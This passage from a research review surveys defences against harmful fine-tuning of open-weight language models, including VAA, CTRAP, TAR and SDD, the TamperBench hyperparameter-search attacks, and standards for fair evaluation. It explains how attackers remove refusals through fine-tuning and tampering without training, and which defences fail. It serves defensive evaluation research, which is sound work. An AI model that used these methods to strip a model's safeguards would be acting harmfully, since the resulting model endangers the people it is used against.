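Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) is the only defence that kept harmfulness low throughout on any of the four models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, designed it after finding that fine-tuning weakens some refusals much more than others. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data, then grouped as vulnerable the examples from its safety training that it began to answer harmfully. Many of these examples also failed when the researchers changed the task or the share of harmful data. Ordinary safety training tends to neglect the vulnerable group because it minimises the average loss and this group is the smaller one.

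VAA repeats the safety training with a separate objective for each group $i$:

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\|}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the group's loss on safe answers, and $\epsilon_i$ is a step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that raises this loss fastest. The weight $\lambda$ grows from 0 to 1, so the model learns first to refuse and then to keep refusing after a disturbance. At each step, the training software picks group $i$ with probability $q_i$, multiplies that probability by $e^{\eta f_i/q_i}$, and rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose both groups start at 50% and $\eta = 0.1$. Picking a group with an objective of 2 raises its probability to 60%, compared with 55% for an objective of 1. Over many steps, training concentrates on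 whichever group the model handles worse.

In the designers' tests, this helped moderately. They fine-tuned a Llama model with seven billion weights on four tasks, using up to 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. On average, the model gave harmful answers to 24.8% of harmful prompts with VAA, compared with 34.5% after ordinary safety training and 34.8% with Booster. The designers did not test purely harmful data and acknowledge that VAA does not fully prevent the loss of refusals.

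The VAA version of Zephyr was nearly immune to 9,000 harmful examples, which those results give no reason to expect. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. Damage to the model is a likely explanation. Before any attack, the VAA version had a capability of 42.5%, while the undefended version had 66.4%. StrongREJECT gives low scores to both refusals and rambling, and Zloczower and colleagues print no answers that would show which the model produced. Either way, few developers would want to release a model that had lost 24 points of capability.

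On Qwen3, VAA behaved more like a self-destruction defence, although it was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. At every learning rate, capability fell as harmfulness rose, and at the highest rate it ended close to the level of random guessing.

CTRAP is meant to cause this kind of collapse, but on Zephyr it lowered capability by only seven points while harmfulness rose to 0.521. The drop is probably real, because a score near 50% on a 600-question test has a sampling error of about two points. It is also modest, and the attacker still ends up with a harmful model that mostly works.

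The study has several limits, most of which the researchers point out. They ran each attack with one seed, one dataset and one training loss. All the attacks used LoRA, so the results provide little evidence about full fine-tuning. The researchers also used the capability questions to choose settings for four of the defences, so the test isn't independent. They had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They tested no information-removal defence, and they left out SEAM, whose designers have the best evidence of a lasting collapse. SDD is therefore the only coupling defence in the results.

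### TamperBench and the search for better attacks

A real attacker would try more than three learning rates. In *TamperBench*, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. For each fine-tuning attack, they used software to search for the best settings, trying 40 combinations with 1,350 training examples and at most 1,024 steps. They then kept the trial that produced the most harmful model among those that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

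This rule suits self-destruction defences well because an attack succeeds only if the search finds settings that make the model harmful and leave it capable. Such a defence should make that combination impossible.

The search found an attack that reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with defences built in. One of the five, TAR, lowered the worst StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. When a language model graded the answers instead, the score rose to 24%.

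Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences on Llama-3-8B, its Instruct version and Qwen3-8B. SDD, Booster and two other methods barely helped. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. An attacker who chose the settings well could therefore avoid most of the damage that SDD is meant to make harmful training cause. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

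Two defences, T-Vaccine and CTRL (which rewrites training data into a more predictable form), damaged the Llama models before any attack, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%. Attackers still reached an average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

A rebuilt defence can fail because the copy is faulty, so the researchers checked each one against a simpler attack, in some cases one from the original paper. The results were mixed:

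- Booster lowered harmfulness after a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03.
- T-Vaccine did better than its designers had reported, with 7% harmful answers instead of 15%.
- TAR made only a small difference, with an average of 0.717 over five attacks from its own paper, compared with 0.760 for the undefended model.
- CTRL made the model forget too much when trained for the published 50 epochs, so the researchers used five.
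- RSN-Tune, which retrains a small set of "safety neurons", showed no benefit, even with its designers' own code.

Since most of the copies did protect against a weaker attack, faulty copying probably explains only a small part of the later failures.

Some of these defences may still be useful against less determined attackers. In one experiment, the attacker had at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and the defenders tuned their settings against that attack. Booster then reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. But against the full LoRA attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with both Booster and a simplified version of TAR, whether tuned or not.

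Choosing the best of 40 trials probably overstates an attack's typical strength a little, because some trials score well by luck, but an attacker can also choose the best trial. A bigger limitation is that *TamperBench* includes only one self-destruction defence, SDD, so nobody has yet searched this thoroughly for ways around CTRAP or SEAM.

### What a fair test has to report

Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps. Much of this difference would disappear if designers tested and reported more carefully.

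Researchers should state which attacks a defence is meant to stop before they test it. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this to the rating of household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but not necessarily for longer. A defence that works against 64 training steps on mostly harmless data could have a similar rating, and might be valuable to a fine-tuning service that limits uploads.

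Testers have to vary the attack budget within the stated limits. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recommended doubling the number of steps in an attack on an image classifier to see whether the attack becomes more successful. If it does, the earlier test was too short. Zloczower and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning and recommend plotting the model's harmfulness and capability as the attack continues, alongside those of an undefended model under the same attack.

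Repeated runs matter because an attacker needs only one success. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. An average over runs or over different attacks hides this risk, so a fair report also gives the worst result. For example, most of the attacks behind TAR's biosecurity average were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. LoRA largely defeated the defence, but only two attacks used it, so it hardly affected the average.

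The defence, the attack and the test should also each use separate data. In the RepNoise experiments, 75.3% of the test examples appeared in the data for the defence and the attack.

Capability tests before the attack need to include long written answers. Qi, Wei and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its TAR version on a wide range of tasks:

| Test | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
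| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI (%) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The TAR model's MMLU score fell moderately, but the model could solve hardly any school mathematics problems, and it complied more often with harmful requests outside biology. It also often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions.

How a test is given can affect the score as much as which test is chosen. An earlier version of the TAR model scored 25% on WMDP's biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in Llama's chat format and read the whole answer. The version of the judge also affects scores. After malicious attacks, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.85 with one version of the judge and 0.76 with another, so a report has to name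 the version.

Tests of self-destruction defences should also include sample answers, to show whether an attacked model is refusing or producing gibberish. Testers should try to repair a collapsed model and report how much training they used. They should also run benign fine-tuning at the same learning rates as the attack, because a model that survives harmless training only at a low rate could still collapse when an honest user trains it at a higher one.

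An attacker may not need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes tests of three open-weight models, including a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, against tampering that leaves the weights unchanged and takes fewer resources than training. The tampering substantially increased harmful answers. An attack that involves no training doesn't trigger a safeguard that depends on harmful training to set off the collapse.
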